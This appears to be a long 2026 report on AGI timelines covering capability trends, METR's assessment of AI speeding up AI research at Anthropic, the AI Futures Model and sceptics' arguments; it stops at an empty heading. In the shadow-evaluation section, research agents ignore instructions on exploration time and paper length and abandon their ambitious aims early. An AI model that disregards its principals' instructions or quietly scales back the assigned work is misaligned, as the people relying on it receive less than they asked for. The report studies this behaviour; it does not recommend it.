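Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the top score on its capabilities index (ECI) had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at that rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that ECI progress became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, so the speed-up wasn't confined to METR's programming tasks.

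Extending the trend line is an easy way to predict the ECI's value in 2028, but nobody has shown what score would amount to AGI. If we invent a threshold of 200, the trend would reach it in about 1.9 years, in autumn 2028. With an invented threshold of 250, it would take 5.4 years, until spring 2032. The index also can't reveal weaknesses in skills that its benchmarks don't test, which may be why its two highest-scoring models fell short on Epoch AI's own office work.

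### What would turn a trend into an AGI date

Reading a date for AGI off either trend requires a threshold, and the time horizon at least offers some meaningful candidates. A working year is a natural choice, because few people work longer than that on a single task without help or new instructions. But choosing five years instead of a month delays the date by almost two years at the fast rate and more than three at the slow one.

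Reading a date off the trend also requires the pace to hold. Progress could slow if companies can't keep increasing their spending on training. It could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress there at roughly twice its earlier rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if such acceleration compounds.

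Most importantly, ability at tidy, checkable tasks has to carry over to everything else, or at least ability at everything else has to grow at a similar rate. A constant gap would not delay AGI by much. If an AI's horizon on messy work were always 33 times shorter than its horizon on METR's tasks, it would be about five doublings behind. Messy work would then reach any given horizon 18 months later if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about three years later if they double every seven months.

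If the gap is widening, the delay could be far longer. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on the METR trend. Four months is too short to establish a growth rate, especially if employees gave the models harder work as the models improved. A few years of such data, on a fixed set of tasks, would help to date AGI more than refining the estimate of the doubling time in software.

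## How does AI that speeds up AI research change the dates?

A trend line gives the right date only if progress keeps its past pace. AI now does part of the research that produces better AI, and each improvement could speed up that research further. If this feedback loop is strong, AI could cover most of the remaining distance to AGI in the final year or two, while a weak loop would bring AGI only slightly earlier than the trend suggests.

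### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI adds research labour. More labour increases total research effort, but less than proportionally, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. More effort then makes AI more capable, by an amount that depends on how hard new ideas are to find.

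A small model puts a number on each stage. Suppose hardware stays fixed and better software keeps doubling effective compute. Each doubling multiplies research labour by m, and multiplying labour by m multiplies research effort by m^b. Each doubling also takes k times as much effort as the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The time for each doubling, divided by the time for the previous one, is then:

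ratio = k / m^b

Progress speeds up if the ratio is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1. In the table, the first doubling always takes six months.

| Case | m | b | k | Ratio | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong loop | 4 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1 |
| New ideas get harder to find more quickly | 4 | 0.55 | 3 | 1.40 | 6, 8.4, 11.8, 16.4 |
| Scarce computing power limits experiments | 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 6, 6.4, 6.8, 7.2 |

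The 0.55 comes from a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). In the formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. The other numbers are invented.

With the strong loop, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. That can't happen, because companies need time to train each model, but progress could go a long way before it reached that limit. More hardware can also strengthen a weak loop. If the company in the second row quadrupled its research compute during each doubling, its research effort would quadruple too, and the ratio would fall from 1.40 to 0.75.

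Some algorithms pay off only in large training runs, so AI systems doing research on fixed hardware would lack one source of the software progress that companies have made so far. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this would weaken the feedback loop only slightly, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

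### Faster staff and faster progress

Claims about how much AI helps can refer to how fast a company's staff work or to how fast its AI improves. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the speedup in staff work. By its definition, AI is speeding up a company's labour 4× if the company would be just as well off with technical staff who had no AI tools but did everything at four times normal speed, including meetings and thinking as well as coding.

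Making staff 1.7 times as productive speeds up progress by much less than a factor of 1.7. Cotra points out that effective compute is the product of training compute and software efficiency, and research labour improves only the software. Software research also needs experiments, so if labour and experiments matter about equally, the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of labour.

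Suppose software normally accounts for half to two-thirds of progress. If staff work 1.7 times as fast, software improves about 1.3 times as fast (the square root of 1.7), and overall progress speeds up by 15–20%. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software would have to improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, which would require staff to work about four to six times as fast.

Cotra similarly calculated that doubling the pace of progress would require a staff speed-up of roughly 4× to 9×. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speed-up might be about 10×. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12×.

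That match is less impressive than it looks, because people judge their own productivity badly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts output instead, and reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was speeding up labour even 4×, though that judgement dates from the time of an earlier model, Claude Mythos.

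An experiment can measure the speed-up without relying on self-reports. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8× speed-up. This was a pilot on one well-defined task, and it compared one model with another rather than with no AI. Still, a gain of that size between two models released in the same year suggests that the first stage of the loop is strong.

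### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence about the whole loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models free of charge. As Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

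METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

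Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration because, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's released models fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The latest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation hard to defend. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

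When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. One is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. If so, the company's later progress looks faster than it was, and 1.9 is too high. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing their scores may be misleading.

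METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80% guess because, according to METR, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

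METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on anything redacted, so its report deserves more trust than a company's own summary would. But outsiders still can't verify the 80% figure, so it should carry less weight than the 1.9.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In a private version of the report, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

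The difference matters because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is crossed when the pace of progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

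### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Tadepalli accepts that progress sped up but thinks less than half of the acceleration came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used for research. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power.

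Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute both grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms) and compute supplies 45%. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%. This estimate is rough, and one could object that Anthropic wouldn't have bought all that computing power if AI hadn't made it useful. The distinction between labour and compute matters for a forecast because AI labour can keep growing as models improve, but a company can't keep multiplying its research compute for long if the world's chip production grows only 2.5× a year.

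Davidson concludes that the evidence is a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. A moderate rise in ability produced a large rise in useful labour, so the first stage of the feedback loop looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. A shortage of computing power also didn't stop progress from roughly doubling, which counts against the strictest claims about bottlenecks. But a shortage could still slow progress later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible claim. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

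### Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company when it assessed the risks from automated AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

On 29 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview in which Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI much more credit. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in how good the Gemini 4 models are and how quickly they were released. Google released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. AI now helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that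 this process runs by itself, and said people would keep overseeing it.

The two statements don't necessarily conflict. AI could do a large share of the work while the overall pace stays the same, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Things may also have changed between the first Gemini 4 model and the fourth. But the October finding is better evidence, because it came from a formal assessment of the overall pace, while "a major factor" is vague.

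Google's experience is a good reason not to assume that every company has sped up as much as Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against a forecast of when AI will first automate AI research, because that date depends on the first company to do it.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote much of *AI 2027*, has built a detailed public model of the loop, with three main milestones. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

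TED-AI is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI and comes close to superintelligence. SAR is narrower than AGI, because an AI could be superb at AI research and still be a poor lawyer.

The model begins by estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The first version based this estimate on an assumed time horizon for such a coder. Nobody knows which horizon is right, so in August 2026 the project added two alternatives. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters prefer the other, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

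The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a constant rate. If uplift is now u, has to reach U, and the gain doubles every d months, the wait in months is:

t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put uplift in August at 2×, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20×. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If uplift in August was only 1.2×, the wait is 33 months and the date moves to spring 2029.

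To get from there to SAR, AI also needs research taste, which is skill at choosing worthwhile experiments. The model relies on estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves as it becomes more capable, and of how much more a top researcher's taste is worth than a typical researcher's. The forecasters estimate that it is worth about four times as much. The model also includes growth in computing power and human staff, and the time it takes to train a new AI system before anyone can benefit from a new algorithm.

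Each forecaster supplies a range for every parameter. The model then runs many simulations to produce a probability curve for each milestone, which the forecasters adjust by judgement. In August, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for things the model leaves out.

### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 was their most likely single year but that their median dates were somewhat later, so they were not predicting that superintelligence would probably arrive that year.

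Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. That rate would put the leap from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029.

By April, Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median had moved to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the change partly to METR's revised time horizons and to strong results from new models. Kokotajlo now thought horizons were doubling every four months rather than every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the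 new rate, and is based more on judgement than on the trend.

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. Within a week of METR's assessment in November, all the forecasters expected SAR in 2027. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They counted 80% of the extra 0.9, which is about 0.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then tried several simple ways of extrapolating from the new evidence.

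| What they extended | Predicted date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The recent rate of progress, in a straight line, until AI has enough research taste | July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the parameters |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago |
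| A toy model by Davidson that assumes an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automating AI research, so their dates are too late if that feedback loop is strong. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The February date gets later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2× in May, because that rules out many of the fastest-growing ones.

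The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears because the methods mostly draw on the same company's data, and several depend directly on METR's estimate. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3, roughly what METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 would imply, the extrapolations that start from 1.7 would give later dates.

Lifland and colleagues don't know why their model was so inaccurate. They considered wrong parameter values and flaws in the model's structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One clue from their extrapolations is that each extra ECI point must recently have been adding more to research speed than the previous ones did. Another is that in a typical simulation that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is more than the simple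 extrapolation assumes.

How the new evidence compares with *AI 2027* also depends heavily on the measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7× speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam, using data on employees' research tasks, finds that the 80% time horizons in the scenario are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. These figures describe different companies and different quantities, so both could be right. But it would be odd for AI to make researchers several times faster while remaining so unreliable on their longer tasks, unless the researchers are very good at splitting the work into short ones.

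Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects mainly to the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats reaching TED-AI as more of the same research. Many people who expect AGI to take longer think that further progress will depend on things outside AI companies, such as collecting data from other fields. For example, an AI that excels at experiments on language models could still lack the records it would need to learn to run a hospital. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings can't settle this disagreement. They support the forecast for SAR much better than the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

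### If companies or governments slow down

All the November dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no substantial deliberate slowdown. Until August, the project had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for a slowdown. An overall forecast also has to account for the chance of one. Suppose TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

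A slowdown is a serious possibility. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a SAR (make sure it pursues the goals the companies intend).

How much a slowdown would delay SAR depends partly on what the slowdown restricts. Tadepalli thinks the importance of research compute strengthens the case for regulating it. Greenblatt's formula implies that halving a company's research compute would slow its software progress by about 27%. It also implies that a regulator would have to cut research compute by about 94% to cancel out a tenfold gain in labour, although nobody has tested whether the formula holds for a change that large.

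## Why do some informed people still expect AGI to take decades?

The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts AGI around 2050. People who expect a long wait have several separate reasons, so a good rebuttal of one may not weaken the others.

### Something essential is missing

Many sceptics think current methods lack an ingredient that larger training runs won't supply. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that systems trained mostly on text don't learn how the physical world works. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules. François Chollet, who designs reasoning tests, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up unfamiliar skills. Current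 models look much less impressive by that measure, because they need far more text than anyone could read.

In late 2025, two researchers from OpenAI's founding team made similar points in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Andrej Karpathy thought the remaining problems were tractable but put AGI a decade away.

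Doubts like these were common among respondents to a survey in a March 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*). According to AAAI (2025), the survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them mainly academics and about 20% students. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic.

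Later results count against the belief about reasoning. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, and the models involved are still mainly neural networks, though a defender of the belief could call the programs and proof checkers they use symbolic parts. The researchers also named long-term planning as an obstacle, which AI has partly overcome. In METR's tests, leading models now finish well-specified tasks that take a person about a week. Causal reasoning is harder to judge, but models must be capable of some of it to find and fix faults in complicated software.

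Learning on the job remains an obstacle. Charlie O'Neill, a researcher at the company Baseten, discussed the problem in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He said that a model starts to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates on one customer's work, according to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese summary of the debate. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

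Learning to act in the physical world also remains an obstacle. AAAI argues that an AI can't learn this just by reading text or watching video, partly because people rarely write down the mundane facts that everyone knows. How much this delays AGI depends on whether the definition of AGI includes physical work, as the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) does.

Even if current AI lacks something essential, finding it may not take decades. The AAAI question was about scaling current approaches, but companies also invent new ones. *Continual Learning*, an essay on AI's missing ability to keep learning, concludes that this gap makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict, not that it will be late. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks poor judgement still holds models back in research and engineering, but he expects AI to beat top human experts at all cognitive work on a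 computer within three or four years.

Developers might also get around the problem by retraining models often. The three researchers expected new model versions to arrive weekly, then daily and eventually hourly. If a company could retrain a model every night on the day's work, customers might hardly care that it learned nothing during the day. But the company would still need to keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier, or have enough computing power to train it from scratch each time.

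O'Neill raised the possibility that AI might need a fundamentally new method to become much smarter and that existing AI might be unable to invent it, which would be a harder problem to get around. O'Neill's example is the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text. O'Neill thinks that choice came from human intuition and that working toward existing targets would not have led to it. If AGI needs another such insight, automating the rest of AI research might not bring it much closer.

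### Work that a computer can't mark

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does tasks that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, and how well it does open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but they think most tests of progress towards self-improvement measure the wrong kind of work.

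In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any other submission.

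The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had proposed directions close to the original authors', then dismissed them after trying them on tiny or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent and ignored instructions on exploration time and paper length.

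Bias probably doesn't explain the result, although the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So the software could recognise poor research but had great trouble turning it into good research.

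Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but that model is no longer the latest either. A single round of tests also can't show that the gap is growing. METR's tests of judgement had similar results, with researchers finding none of the models' proposals useful, but they have the same limits.

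Agents do better on open-ended projects with a clearer finish. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The project was long and messy, but it was clear when it was done. The agents were worst at deciding whether a research question had been answered well enough, which takes much more judgement.

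### Why Patel changed his mind

In a June 2025 essay, Patel explained why he didn't think AGI was right around the corner and called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

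Mathematics did a lot to persuade Patel. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and two years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He acknowledges the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful mathematical questions or opening up new fields, but replies that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either.

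He thinks this kind of ability will matter even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so even a large number of proofs gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Persistent trial and error and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields could find many such methods. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many of its ingredients were already known. That suggests a more ordinary route to breakthroughs than O'Neill's GPT story, though both are only anecdotes.

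Patel also cites METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled, along with figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. The OpenAI figure is weak evidence because it measures how much AI people use, not what they get from it.

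Cindy Wu, a critic of *The avalanche*, objected that somebody has to define a score before a model can improve it. In Wu's view, most of the work of building AGI is turning fuzzy goals into scores that a model can't game. Patel (2026) replied in the essay's sequel, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that good measures exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text kept out of its training, how fast it masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

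Prediction error is the easiest of these to use, but a model can do very well on it and still be a poor researcher, as the shadow evaluations suggest. The other tests are closer to what people mean by intelligence, but they are slower to run, and nobody knows how far progress on them would carry over to an ordinary job.

Wu also asked where the training data would come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data improved pre-training (the stage when a model learns to predict text) more than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering it and generating artificial examples. AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, which makes automation look easier. But the study covered public text collections, and many jobs depend on knowledge that those collections don't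 contain.

Patel still thinks models lack basic learning abilities. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he now thinks AI can automate AI research despite this weakness, and that a year of automated research could bring as much progress as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He expects that much progress to supply the missing abilities. This last step is the least certain, because nobody knows whether more research of the current kind would produce those abilities.

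### The slowest input

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has made perhaps the best case for later dates. In April 2025 he told Patel that he expected an AI remote worker able to do "literally everything" to arrive around 2045. That interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which also included his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when more horsepower was only one change alongside others in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived. On this view, very smart AI would also be one of many changes, and the economy would need the others before machines could do all its work.

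In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was now 2040. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, though in the conversation itself he said 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that serious preparation was warranted at either probability.

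They disagree mainly about whether to expect a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving AI, with roughly fixed computing power and real-world data, until it makes, say, ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that this will happen.

A simple formula shows what such a burst would require. Suppose AI does some of the research k times faster, but a share s of the original time, perhaps spent waiting for experiments, can't go any faster. The overall speed-up is:

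speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If AI can't speed up the tasks that take 10% of research time, research can never go more than ten times faster, however much AI speeds up the rest. Making ten years of progress in six months requires a 20-fold speed-up, so those tasks would have to take less than 5% of research time. METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up only shows that they take less than 50%, so it can't settle whether a 20-fold speed-up is possible.

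The formula is too strict if better ideas can replace experiments. Greenblatt's formula allows some replacement and sets no ceiling on the speed-up. Under it, a 20-fold speed-up with fixed computing power would take about 230 times as much research labour, which might be possible with enough copies of an AI researcher. Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove limits fairly quickly, including the need for huge amounts of data.

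Erdil's median doesn't show how uneven his forecast is. If an explosion before 2029 would lead straight to full automation, his numbers imply a 30% chance that full automation arrives in the twelve years after 2028. If no explosion has happened by the start of 2029, that works out to about 4% a year. At that constant rate, his median would then move to about 2046. He therefore sees a serious chance of AGI very soon, but if it doesn't come, the probability rises only slowly.

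### Slow institutions and high costs

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that even very capable AI can take a long time to change how people live. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't predicting that AI will matter little. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want people to ask how to make testing faster instead of treating the delay as fixed.

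This argument supports later dates for AI's economic effects much more than for its abilities. If an AI designed a drug in 2028 and trials took six years, patients would get the drug in 2034, even though the AI had the ability in 2028. A hospital's refusal to use AI therefore wouldn't delay HLMI.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. That could be true even if AI takes over AI research in 2027. He also allows that recursive self-improvement could eventually break the pattern of slow change.

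Slow adoption could still delay more capable AI in two ways. If hospitals, courts and factories don't use AI much, developers will collect less of the data they need to train it for such work. And if customers don't pay enough, investors may stop funding larger training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that a long-running Stanford study found that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that scaling is hitting limits. In the same week, Epoch AI reported a record score on its capabilities index, so any such limits hadn't yet stopped models improving. A shortage of money would be a more believable cause of delay than limits to scaling.

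### What would change their minds

Waiting until 2029 would only partly settle the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Suppose someone thinks their models of AI progress are equally likely to be right, and that the chance of an explosion before 2029 is 20% under Erdil's model and 55% under Kokotajlo's. An explosion by then would raise the probability that Kokotajlo's model is right to 73% (0.55 / 0.75), while the absence of one would lower it to 36% (0.45 / 1.25). More specific observations could test each argument better.

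| Reason to expect a long wait | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't learn on the job | New models still forget old skills after many small updates | One model gets steadily better at a job for months and keeps its other abilities |
| Open-ended work improves slowly | The newest models keep failing shadow evaluations while their scores on checkable tasks rise | The original authors accept most of the AI's papers, across many research questions |
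| The slowest input limits research | Progress levels off at about twice its old pace as AI does more of the work | Progress becomes many times faster without much more computing power |
| Institutions delay use | Highly capable AI stays on sale for years with little effect on productivity | Companies and regulators reorganise quickly around it |

Erdil also made predictions that people can check in a year. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If AI fails at these, even his dates may be too early. Success alone would fit his forecast and Kokotajlo's equally well. But if AI also learned new games as quickly as people do, that would be strong evidence against the claim that current methods can't produce efficient learners.

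## Whose recent forecasts have been most accurate?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2032 or 2050 yet, but many of the people who give AGI dates have also forecast test scores, revenue and jobs, and some of those deadlines have passed. *AI 2027* and the heads of AI companies have predicted the growth of AI's abilities more accurately than superforecasters or AI researchers have, though they usually predicted somewhat faster growth than occurred. Forecasters who expected little change in jobs and economic growth by now have been right.

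A score is informative only if the forecaster could have been wrong in either direction. Someone who gives 80% ranges should miss about one time in five, with some outcomes above the range and some below it. If nearly all the misses are on the same side, the forecaster has probably misjudged the pace of change.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. Four of its results concern AI: three benchmarks, and the gold-medal score that AI systems reached in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given the gold-medal score a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%. Across all four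 results, superforecasters gave what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

Yet superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over the whole set of questions. Superforecasters tend to expect slow change, which probably made them less accurate on AI and more accurate elsewhere. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000.

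Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits both rules, but the result is still some support for extending trends over a year or two. It does not show that every trend can be extended indefinitely. For example, Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did in early 2026, it would equal the world's current GDP by early 2028.

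### Forecasts for 2025

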